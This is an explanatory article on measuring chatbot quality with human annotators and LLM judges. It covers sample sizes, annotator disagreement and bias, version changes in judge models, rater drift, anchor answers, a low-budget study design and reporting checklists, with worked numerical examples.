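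One judge may also lack the time to make enough comparisons to detect a small difference. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) estimates the number of side-by-side comparisons needed as 2.63/δ², where δ is the better system's margin over 50%. If a system wins 56% of 50 trial comparisons, δ is 0.06 and the full study needs about 731. An evaluator who can collect only 500 and finds no difference should suspect that the study was too small before concluding that the systems are equal. The trial result is also imprecise, since a win rate from 50 comparisons has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

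A safety claim depends on the share of dangerous answers that the expert would recognise. Suppose the expert reads 300 random answers and finds none dangerous. At 95% confidence, the true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as 1% if the expert would recognise all of them, or 2% if they would recognise only half.

### Disagreement as information

A company with one annotator never finds out where a second expert would have disagreed. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) criticise the assumption that every question has a single right label, especially for subjective matters such as harmful intent. If six of ten people find a reply offensive, a majority vote gives it the same label as a reply that offends all ten. Korn and Welty think it is as important to understand why people disagree as to know where they agree.

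*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) distinguishes tasks that have a correct label, for which a panel of people is the best available substitute, from tasks in which the panel's preferences are the standard. In the second kind, disagreement affects legitimacy. If people cannot agree on which posts a website should remove, its manager may conclude that no removal policy would have enough public support. Labels from a single annotator would not reveal this disagreement, even if they covered every post.

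Disagreement can be useful at a support desk too. Suppose one employee approves the assistant's advice to correct an invoice directly, and another rejects it because some customers have already closed their accounts for the year. Both are right about some customers, so the assistant should ask whether the year's accounts are closed. Husain and Shankar note that disagreement can expose unclear instructions or missing information, and they want companies with several annotators to measure it.

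The two views therefore conflict less than they seem. An expert can still make the final decision after hearing a colleague's objection, and the company then knows which alternative it rejected. But some disagreements arise only because one annotator was tired or misread the question. To find out why the annotators disagreed, someone has to ask them, which takes time that appointing a benevolent dictator was supposed to save.

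### More answers or more judges

A company that can pay for more judging can have its expert judge more answers or bring in other experts. More answers from the same expert reduce random error but not bias. Suppose an assistant is right 70% of the time, and the expert passes 95% of its correct answers but also 40% of its wrong ones. The expected pass rate is 78.5%, 8.5 points too high, however many answers the expert judges.

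| Answers judged | Standard error | 95% interval around a pass rate of 78.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8 points | 67% to 90% |
| 200 | 2.9 points | 73% to 84% |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 76% to 81% |
| 5,000 | 0.6 points | 77% to 80% |

With 50 answers, the interval includes the true 70% only because it is so wide. With 200 or more, it is narrow enough to exclude 70%, so a company that paid for 5,000 verdicts would publish a figure that is very precise but wrong.

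Adding judges raises two separate questions, namely how many people take part and how many of them judge each answer. Suppose *J* judges share the work equally and each of *N* answers gets *K* ratings. The standard error of the average rating is then roughly

√(σ*ⱼ*²/*J* + σ*ₐ*²/*N* + σ*ₑ*²/(*NK*)),

where σ*ⱼ* is the standard deviation of the judges' biases, σ*ₐ* that of the answers' quality and σ*ₑ* that of the remaining noise. The table uses values of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6 stars and a budget of 300 ratings.

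| Judges | Answers | Ratings per answer | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 1 | 0.50 stars |
| 3 | 300 | 1 | 0.29 stars |
| 3 | 100 | 3 | 0.30 stars |
| 10 | 300 | 1 | 0.17 stars |
| 10 | 30 | 10 | 0.22 stars |

Most of the improvement comes from having more people. With three judges, it hardly affects the average whether each rates a different 100 answers or all three rate the same 100, but rating the same answers also shows where they disagree. The formula is a simple case of generalizability theory and leaves out any bias that all the judges share. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* uses the theory to calculate how many items and raters a study needs, but warns that a reliable score may not be valid.

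Published advice on how many ratings to collect per answer seems contradictory. Riley and colleagues compared one rating per translation with two ratings on half as many texts, and recommend a single rating. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They built a simulator from five sets of human ratings, including judgements of toxic comments and unsafe chatbot conversations. They used it to generate ratings for two models, one deliberately made worse, and tested how reliably each design detected the difference. The designs used 100 to 50,000 ratings in total, with 1 to 500 per item. For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one measure, and the adequate design with the fewest total ratings almost always had more than ten per item.

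*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) also reports gains from as many as 100 ratings per item. The best number of ratings per item can rise when researchers account for each rater's habits. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), doing so raised it from 40 to 100 for one collection of chatbot conversations and from 9 to 20 for toxic comments.

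Much of the conflict disappears once the purpose is clear. Korn and Welty, who worked on *Forest vs Tree*, explain that more items help most when the aim is to match the majority's verdict, and more raters when it is to capture the range of opinion. Whether a comment is toxic depends on who reads it, so a study of toxicity needs many raters. A question about an export limit has one answer, so asking ten experts would mostly waste their time. A support desk should therefore follow the translation study for most questions and save larger panels for the few on which informed people differ.

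Research on labelling training data is weak support for relying on one annotator in an evaluation. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) showed that, under its assumptions, labelling each example once is the best use of a fixed budget if workers are right at least 82.5% of the time. But its method finds unreliable workers by comparing each worker's labels with the predictions of a model trained on everyone's, so it needs many workers. If one person supplied all the labels, the model would learn that person's habits, and the comparison would reveal little. Wrong labels also matter more in an evaluation, because every wrong verdict is counted in the error rate, while a model can still learn the right pattern if some of its training labels are wrong in scattered places.

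### Checking a single annotator

A company that has already used one expert can still check the result. Suppose the expert spent 20 hours judging 400 answers, at three minutes each, and passed 80% of them. The times below are illustrative.

| Remedy | Extra time | What it reveals | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second annotator judges 80 random answers | 4 hours | How often two experts disagree and which is stricter | Mistakes that both make |
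| The first annotator judges 40 answers again weeks later | 2 hours | Inconsistency | False beliefs the annotator still holds |
| The annotator answers 40 new questions before seeing the assistant's answers | 6 hours | Omissions, and approval won by fluent wording | Facts the annotator does not know |
| An adjudicator settles 12 disagreements | 3 hours | Which annotator was right | Mistakes on which both agreed |
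| The evaluator reports a range over plausible error rates | Under an hour | How far the result depends on the judge | Where in the range the truth lies |

Suppose both annotators pass 54 of the 80 answers and both fail 14. The first passes another ten that the second fails, and the second passes two that the first fails. Kappa is about 0.61, which seems respectable, but the first annotator's pass rate is 80% and the second's is 70%. If neither annotator were stricter, 12 disagreements would split at least this unevenly only about 4% of the time. An evaluator who reported only kappa would hide the more important finding that the pass rate depends on who judged the answers.

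The 80 answers should include passes as well as failures, because the mistakes that the first annotator missed are among the passes. Random selection is the simplest way to ensure this. A more complex selection method may be worthwhile where experts are very expensive. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh et al., 2026) cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for oncologists. Its method chooses a subset on which several language models agree with an LLM judge about as closely as they do on the whole collection, before people label any of it. The average error in estimating the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores was 18.7% lower than with random subsets. However, the method deliberately gives up the guarantee of an unbiased estimate, and it measures correlation rather than missed mistakes, so it does not replace the random sample here.

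When the first annotator judges answers again, the evaluator should hide the old verdicts and ask whether each answer was correct on the date it was given. If the annotator reverses 4 of 40 verdicts on factual questions, one of the two verdicts on each of those answers must be wrong. So at least 4 of the 80 verdicts, or 5%, were wrong, and the true figure could be much higher.

Adjudication can show which annotator was right. Husain and Shankar suggest that annotators first judge independently, then discuss which part of the guidelines caused each disagreement, add a rule and relabel the affected answers. A domain expert decides any remaining cases and records the reason. An expert who was one of the two annotators may simply confirm their own verdict. For factual questions, the adjudicator should check the product and not know who gave which verdict.

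Suppose the adjudicator finds that eight of the ten answers that only the first annotator passed are wrong, and that both answers that only the second passed are correct. If the annotators were right whenever they agreed, the share of correct answers in the sample is (54 + 2 + 2)/80 = 72.5%. Testing some of the 54 joint passes in the product would show whether that assumption is safe.

### Judging before seeing the answer

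A fluent answer can persuade an annotator who would have answered differently without it. A machine's verdict can sway reviewers in a similar way. The University of New Hampshire paper *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites a 2024 experiment by Agudo and colleagues, in which people who saw a system's assessment first usually agreed with it even when it was wrong. People who judge first avoid this, but they get no help with long answers and complicated criteria, which two annotators may interpret differently.

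The article proposes that experts list the pieces of information a good answer to each question needs, and that a language model check the assistant's answers for them. For the question about exporting invoices, the list might contain the limit, the menu and a warning that drafts are not included. An annotator who has written down the warning will notice if a fluent answer omits it, but may not otherwise.

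Husain and Shankar advise against writing detailed criteria before reading any answers, because reviewers then focus on the list and overlook unanticipated problems. Their advice is sound when the aim is to discover faults. A list written in advance is safer for measuring how often an assistant gets known facts right, though the annotator should be free to accept a correct answer that approaches the question differently.

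### Reporting a range

The last remedy is to correct the pass rate for the expert's likely errors, which needs no further judging. If the evaluator believes that the expert passes 90–98% of correct answers and catches 50–90% of wrong ones, the 80% pass rate implies that the true share of correct answers is between 62.5% and 87.5%. Sampling error widens the range by several points at each end. The evaluator may be reluctant to publish such a wide range, but can use it to decide what further work is worth funding. For example, if a test with planted mistakes established that the expert catches at least 70% of wrong answers, the lower end would rise to 73.5%.

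### One author's audit of an LLM panel

*Mind the Gap*, the study of documentation faults at an Amazon support desk, shows how much a second check of a small sample can add. Three LLM judges produced its main results. One author then judged a sample of the same items without knowing the LLM judges' verdicts or which reply the agent had written.

| Task | Items the author judged | Agreement among the LLM judges (kappa) | Agreement between author and panel (kappa) |
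|---|---|---|---|
| Is a claim correct? | 51 | 0.73 | about 0.30 |
| Is the agent's or the engineer's reply more useful? | 30 | 0.41 | about 0.30 |
| Is the answer before or after a documentation repair better? | 35 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

The LLM judges agreed with each other most on whether claims were correct (0.73), but the author's agreement with them on that task was only fair. Part of the 0.73 came from the many claims that the engineers' replies did not address. On the claims the replies did address, the judges' agreement was 0.50, and they were unanimous on only 39% of the claims the majority marked incorrect.

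On this basis, *Mind the Gap* sensibly treats the benefit of the repairs as confirmed by a human, but describes the accuracy of 81.1% and the preference for the agent's replies as the panel's estimates. The low kappa does not show that the panel was wrong. The author read the claims more leniently and would presumably have given the agent a higher score. But the author had also developed the system and may have recognised its style even without labels. The samples are also small. The 95% confidence interval for the kappa of 0.68, calculated from the 83% raw agreement on 35 pairs, runs from about 0.45 to 0.91.

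With only 116 judgements, the audit showed that a human reader supports one result and that two others remain uncertain. An independent annotator could have made the same judgements and removed the doubt raised by the author's stake in the system.

### A language model as the second reader

Many companies will find it easier to add an LLM judge than a second expert. The judge can read all 400 answers at little cost, and the expert then re-examines only those on which their verdicts differ. Suppose the expert passed 320 answers, of which 60 are wrong. If the judge rejects half of those 60 and wrongly rejects 10% of the 260 correct ones, it will flag 56 answers. Checking these against the product takes about a day and uncovers 30 mistakes.

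The benefit depends on the two readers making different mistakes. If the LLM judge checks answers against the same outdated help pages that misled the expert, it might catch only nine of the 60. The evaluator would then see 35 disagreements instead of 56 and could easily take the closer agreement as a sign that the expert had done well.

The usual way of building such a judge makes this problem worse. Husain and Shankar recommend labelling 100 to 200 examples for each kind of failure and adjusting the judge until it matches the expert's verdicts. They measure separately how many failures it catches and how many good answers it passes, which is better than reporting a single agreement figure. The resulting judge is useful for applying the expert's standards to thousands more answers, but it is a much weaker check on the expert, because the adjustment favours versions that repeat the expert's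 mistakes. The 30 to 50 failures they suggest keeping for testing also give only an imprecise estimate of the share of failures the judge catches. If it catches 34 of 40, the 95% confidence interval runs from 71% to 93%.

Adding more LLM judges may not help if they share a bias. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 11 models graded 1,400 English school essays from four exercises. Two trained people had also graded each essay. On every exercise, all 11 models gave lower average scores than the people did. A majority vote among the models would also have been too strict. The two human raters' averages differed by no more than 1% of the scale on any exercise.

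Asking the same model several times has a similar limitation. Sunkavalli found that one or two repeats were enough to make a judge's scores fairly consistent, but that a human rater's scores were usually closer to a second trained human's than to the judge's.

### A new judge version is a changed instrument

An LLM judge can also change when its provider releases a new version. Sunkavalli tested this with 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. Twelve models, including five pairs of an older and a newer version, graded each essay three times under a plan Sunkavalli fixed before collecting the data.

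| Older and newer version | Change in the average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain. The essays were the same, so a school that moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years would have seen its pupils appear to decline by 133 points. All the models ran on one commercial platform, and its software could have caused part of a change, but the effect on the school would be the same.

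Correcting each version's scores with 100 essays graded by people removed almost all of the false decline on average. Individual grades were still inaccurate. Across the models, the typical error fell only from 191 to 160 points, because each model also gave high scores to different essays than people did.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) examined this second kind of change more closely. Older and newer versions of three open models scored research proposals with the same instructions, and the paper compared which proposals each version placed in the top 30%. Each version also scored the proposals a second time, which works as a null run.

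| Older and newer version | Average score | Top 30% replaced | Increase over a rerun of one version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | More lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | No clear change | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | More lenient | 59% | 14 points |

Gemma is the most worrying case for an operator who watches only the average. Its average barely moved, yet the new version chose many proposals that the old one had not, and chance explains almost none of the difference. It had become harsher on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. Mistral's figure is higher, at 59%, but about 45 points of that would have occurred without any update.

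Mistral's new version had a different fault. It gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each one and listed more defects for flawed proposals than for sound ones. Rewording the prompt partly restored the differences between scores. On 48 examples of code review, the same version distinguished good work from bad. A judge that works well on one kind of text therefore needs a new test before it grades another kind.

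Zhang and Yang recommend a different response to each fault. If only the average score has changed, the operator can recalibrate the scores. If the ranking of items has changed, the operator should rescore the old items or keep the old judge. If the scores no longer distinguish good items from bad, the operator should not use the new judge. Zhang and Yang propose a test of about 200 calls to distinguish these cases, though they set its thresholds after seeing much of their data. They then kept the thresholds fixed and applied the test to GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The test showed that the newer model was stricter, so the recommended response was recalibration. On a larger set of proposals, the two versions disagreed on 33% of the items at the cut-off, and recalibration reduced this to 19%.

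Newer versions of a judge model are not reliably stricter or better. Zhang and Yang describe an earlier audit by Yang and colleagues in which only the smallest of several steps up in size within one model family clearly improved accuracy. An operator that wants to change its judge should therefore have both versions grade the same saved answers, including some that people have judged, while the old version is still available. One of Sunkavalli's twelve models, Claude Sonnet 4, stopped accepting requests between the Portuguese and the English essays, so it has no English scores.

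## When the system, the documents and the annotator all change together

An operator can compare an old LLM judge with its replacement, but a human annotator cannot go back to judging as they did three months ago.

Suppose a support expert judges 150 of a chatbot's answers in March and passes 70% of them. The developers install a new model in April, the writers revise the help pages in May, and in June the same expert judges 150 new answers and passes 78%. Some or all of the 8-point rise may come from changes in the questions, the answer key or how the expert judges, rather than from the company's work.

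### Four changes in one number

The table shows one possible history in which one thing changes at a time. "Assistant" means the whole configuration, including the help pages it answers from.

| Assistant | Questions | Answer key | Expert's standards | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | March | March | March | 70% |
| June | March | March | March | 72% |
| June | June | March | March | 74% |
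| June | June | June | March | 73% |
| June | June | June | June | 78% |

In this history, the new assistant adds 2 points and easier questions add another 2. The updated answer key rejects some answers that the old one accepted, which takes off 1 point. The expert has become more lenient, which adds 5. The observed change is therefore

8 = 2 + 2 − 1 + 5.

The company sees only the first and last rows. The same two figures could also come from an assistant that had become 3 points worse, if easier questions had added 6 points and more lenient judging by the expert had added 5. Judging more answers would not help, because every March answer came from the old assistant, responded to a March question and was judged by the expert's March standards. No two groups of answers in the data differ in only one of these respects.

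Running March's questions through the June assistant would remove the difference in questions. But the expert would judge the new answers by their June standards, so comparing them with March's verdicts would still not separate the assistant's improvement from the expert's leniency.

### Feedback between the evaluation and the chatbot

The changes can also cause one another. One unexpected side effect of Lassche and colleagues' project at AFAS was that employees' feedback helped the documentation team improve weak help pages. Since those pages are also the metric's answer key, one low rating could change both the chatbot's later answers and the standard for judging them.

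Support staff also learned from the chatbot's common mistakes and reworded their questions to get correct answers. This can raise the ratings even if the chatbot stays the same. It also makes the ratings a poorer guide to how well the chatbot will work in AFAS's next step, which is to send some answers straight to customers, because most customers will not have learned how to phrase questions for it.

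Users' wording can have a large effect. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked people to make at least ten attempts to reproduce a picture by describing it to an image generator. They randomly assigned each participant DALL-E 2 or the newer DALL-E 3 without saying which. Several weeks later, they ran both groups' descriptions through both models in the same period, so that a silent update could not distort the comparison. The table shows how much closer the images came to the target than those DALL-E 2 produced from its own users' descriptions, on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1.

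| | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions written for DALL-E 2 | 0 (baseline) | +0.0084 |
| Descriptions written for DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

Jahani and colleagues attribute about half of the total gain of 0.0164 to the model and half to the users, who wrote longer descriptions for DALL-E 3. This split depends on which descriptions the evaluator replays. With the old descriptions, the newer model adds 0.0084, or 51% of the total. With the new ones it adds 0.0144, or 88%, because the new wording did little for the old model. Changing the model and the wording together produced a larger gain than the sum of the gains from changing each alone, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit. The proportions apply to image generators from 2023, but a support desk faces the same ambiguity if it replays only old questions or only new ones.

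Feedback also affects which errors remain. Suppose 300 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the expert notices half of them. The expert passes 850 answers, and the company fixes the 150 errors the expert found. If customers then ask the same questions and the fixes cause no new errors, the pass rate rises to 100%, although 150 answers are still wrong.

The gain of 15 points is real, but the expert's chance of catching a wrong answer has fallen from 50% to zero because the only mistakes left are ones this expert overlooks. An evaluator who corrected the new pass rate with the old figure of 50% would conclude that every answer was correct, when only 85% are. The company needs another expert, or tests in the product itself, to find the remaining mistakes.

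### How a judge's standards change

Rater drift can come from practice, tiredness or a new rating scale. The scale was new at AFAS, where employees had previously accepted or rejected answers and given a short reason for each rejection. The researchers introduced the five-star truthfulness rating during the study and collected the first batch only a few weeks later. They found that an answer's relevance and completeness influenced its truthfulness rating, although employees could rate those qualities separately. If employees became better at distinguishing the three qualities, later truthfulness ratings would measure something slightly different from earlier ones.

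A judge's standards can also change through criteria drift. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes this in a study of nine developers trying out a tool that turns thumbs-up and thumbs-down verdicts into automatic checks. They judged the output of a language model that had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets. Five developers wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them, for example, first rejected any list with an entry that was not a proper noun, but later wanted to accept lists made up mostly of proper nouns.

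One of these two twice rejected an output they thought was acceptable, to stay consistent with their earlier verdicts. An annotator's verdicts can therefore stay consistent even after their opinion has changed.

*Who Validates the Validators?* reports that the developers adjusted their criteria to what the model produced, so any change to the system can set off criteria drift again. This is a reason to doubt that their standards would have settled with more time, although they had at most 40 minutes with the tool. Suppose an updated support chatbot starts to add a link to the help page below each answer. The expert may come to expect the link and fail answers without one, including old answers that they would have passed in March. The update would then have caused the rater drift, and both would begin at the same time. The study did not measure how much criteria drift changes a pass rate.

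### Anchor answers

Organisations that run school tests have the same problem when they reuse a question in a later year. Human raters score the pupils' written answers, and if the raters have become more lenient, the new pupils will seem to do better than the earlier ones. The organisations therefore have some old answers scored again, which is called trend scoring. According to *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025), severe drift in scoring can force testers to leave a question out of the later results.

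Drift is not always that serious. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* summarises research on one testing programme, in which raters became slightly stricter on some aspects of essays and moderately more lenient on others. Together, these shifts changed pupils' scores by less than one point, on tests with score ranges of 432 to 582 points. Measurement Inc. is a scoring company, so it has an interest in this result. Testing programmes also usually train and supervise their raters, while a support expert may judge alone with no written rules.

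A support desk can do the same with *anchor answers*. In the example, the evaluator would mix some of March's answers, unmarked, among June's. Suppose the expert passed 70% of these anchors in March and passes 75% in June. The answers are unchanged, so about 5 of the 8 points come from a change in the expert's grading. The other 3 points are the difference between June's answers (78%) and March's (75%) when the expert judges both in June, and they still combine the effects of the assistant, the questions and the answer key.

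This calculation makes four assumptions:

- The anchors are a random sample of March's answers.
- The expert does not recognise them.
- The expert judges them by what was true in March, since otherwise a changed fact would look like a change in strictness.
- The expert's new leniency raises the pass rate of old and new answers equally.

The last assumption is rarely exactly true. Suppose the expert judged perfectly in March but now passes one wrong answer in six. Of every 100 anchors, 30 are wrong and five of those now pass, which gives the observed 75%. If June's answers include fewer wrong ones, this leniency raises their pass rate less. A pass rate of 78% then means that 73.6% are correct, so the real improvement is 3.6 points instead of 3. That difference hardly matters, but a new version with different faults could cause a much larger one. If the expert had become lenient only about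 missing warnings, and the new version left out more warnings, the anchors would understate the drift.

The figures are also uncertain. Suppose nine of 100 anchors changed from fail to pass and four from pass to fail. McNemar's test, which McKinney and colleagues list for paired yes-or-no results, uses only these 13 changes. If the expert's standards had stayed the same, a split at least this uneven would occur about 27% of the time. The remaining 3 points have a standard error of about 5.5 points, so the company could not claim with any confidence that the assistant had improved.

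An evaluator can create false drift by choosing the anchors badly. Suppose the expert's standards have not changed but some verdicts vary from day to day. On a second reading, the expert passes 94% of the answers that passed before and 14% of those that failed. If the evaluator chooses 50 old passes and 50 old failures, 47 + 7 = 54 will pass, and the expert will seem 4 percentage points more lenient. If about 70% of all the answers originally passed, a random sample of 100 would contain about 70 old passes and 30 old failures. About 66 + 4 = 70 would pass again, so the evaluator would find no drift.

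Donoghue and Sgammato give an extreme example in which the same scoring behaviour looks like no drift, greater leniency or greater strictness, depending only on how testers chose the old answers. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022), in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, showed that weighting the chosen answers by their original shares gives the right result on average, but the usual significance tests may still be unreliable. The 2025 report instead compares the later scores with a second set of scores from the original period. At a support desk, the expert would judge some of March's answers twice in March, so the evaluator would learn how many verdicts change when there is little time for drift.

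### One affordable study

A company that can wait for its results can prevent most of the confusion by having its expert judge all the answers at the end, in random order. Suppose its only expert has time to judge 300 answers, and the company plans to update the model in April and revise the help pages in May. It could run 75 recorded questions four times.

| Run | Model | Help pages | What the comparison shows |
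|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old | Old | The starting point |
| 2 | Old | Old | Against run 1, variation by chance (the null run) |
| 3 | New | Old | Against runs 1 and 2, the effect of the update |
| 4 | New | Revised | Against run 3, the effect of the revised pages |

The next table sets out the work and the confusion that each step removes.

| Step | What the company does | What it rules out or reveals |
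|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Saves the old configuration and a dated copy of the pages, and keeps urgent repairs out of the four runs | Unplanned changes that look like effects of the update |
| Log | Records each live question, its date and any page edit that it prompted | Credit for repairs to the very questions in the test |
| Replay | Draws 38 questions at random from before the update and 37 from after the revision, and puts all of them through every run | A changed mix of questions, and wording that suits only one version |
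| Fix the key | Has the expert judge by the product as it stood on one date, and marks questions whose right answer has changed | A changed answer key |
| Mix | Shuffles the 300 answers and hides which run produced each | Rater drift that coincides with a version |
| Judge twice | Puts 30 of the first answers back, unmarked, among the last | Drift and inconsistency during the judging |
| Report | Gives each run's result, the reversed verdicts and the results with and without questions that prompted an edit | A single figure that hides all of this |

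Before judging starts, the expert should read about 30 other answers from all four runs and write down rules for difficult cases. Most of the criteria drift can then happen on answers that are excluded from the results. If a rule changes later, the expert rechecks the answers it affects.

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) describes a more demanding preparation for subjective judgements. Two or three experts discuss a first group of items and write decision rules. They then judge further groups independently, measure their agreement and revise the rules after each round. One target is a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement similar to kappa) above 0.8. Once the experts have maintained that level for two or three groups, one of them may continue alone.

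A small company may not have three experts available, but an afternoon of work with one colleague would expose rules that two people read differently. Even the full procedure measures agreement only at the start, so the company should still have some answers judged twice to detect later drift.

The practice answers, the 300 answers and the 30 repeats take about 18 hours at three minutes each. Testing doubtful answers in the product would add to this. The result would still be fairly imprecise. If two runs get different verdicts on a fifth of the questions, the study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 14 points. If each version gets different questions, a study with 75 answers per version could detect only a difference of about 20 points. Baltes and colleagues note that related fields commonly use 100 comparisons without justifying the number, and 100 questions would be too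 few to detect a small improvement here.

The plan has other limits. It measures the revised pages only with the new model, and they might have helped the old one by a different amount. Finding out would take a fifth run and 75 more verdicts. If the provider withdraws the old model in April, the company cannot run the later questions on it. Users in recorded conversations cannot react to new answers, and the expert's blind spots affect every run.

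If managers insist on a result in March, the expert has to judge in two periods, and the company needs anchor answers to connect the two sets of judgments. Even a company that judges everything at once should keep 50 to 100 answers as anchors for its next evaluation.

### What reporting guidelines ask for

Researchers have written several checklists for studies of language models, and much of the information these require would be in the model study's log. One of them, CHART, covers studies of chatbots that give health advice. Huo, Collins and colleagues developed it through a survey of 531 people and meetings of a 48-member panel (*Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*, 2025). Its 12 items, divided into 39 parts, require researchers to identify the model, give the dates and places of their queries, explain how they developed their prompts and define the standard for a good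 answer. CHART does not apply to randomised trials or to studies that follow patients over time.

McKinney and colleagues recommend TRIPOD-LLM for medical research more broadly, which has separate items for different study designs and tasks. They add that many journals now require reporting guidelines and that researchers can use a checklist while designing a study.

Baltes and colleagues require researchers to report the exact version of the model or tool, the settings they chose and the date of the study. If the system retrieves documents, researchers must also explain how they stored and retrieved them. Baltes and colleagues only recommend reporting default settings, although providers sometimes change these, as Anthropic did with Claude Code's reasoning effort.

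These requests concern reporting, and Baltes and colleagues say that their guidelines do not replace advice on study design. A company could report its model versions, prompts and dates in full and still have the expert judge March's answers in March and June's in June. Readers would then know when everything changed, but not how much each change contributed to any difference in the results.

Before writing the CHART guideline, Huo and colleagues reviewed 137 studies of chatbots' health advice and found that fewer than 40% reported key details of the queries, such as their date, the number of chat sessions or the number of prompts. The review shows why researchers wanted a guideline, but it can't show whether CHART works because the studies predate it.

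Software engineering has similar gaps. Baltes and colleagues cite a check of 85 papers on language models from two leading conferences in 2024. Eighteen of the papers used OpenAI's models and shared their materials. Only five of those 18 had materials complete enough to run, and none fully reproduced the original results. Another review found at least one problem specific to language models in each of 72 papers on security and software engineering, but the papers discussed only 15.7% of the problems.

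Gomes and colleagues examined 69 research tasks that used language models and found that the researchers had reported at least one threat to validity from the model for 30 of them (43.5%). The researchers reported such threats for 22 of the 42 tasks that the model carried out largely by itself, but for only five of the 13 tasks in which it judged or evaluated something. An unacknowledged error in a judging task is particularly serious because it directly affects the study's scores.

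Completing a checklist does not guarantee a thorough study either. One completed form, *Appendix A. CHART Checklist and Methodological Diagram*, has "N/A" beside the request for a study protocol. But reporting can make a claim more accurate. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information*, which follows CHART, limits its findings to what the public chatbots produced during a defined period and warns against treating them as permanent rankings of the underlying models.
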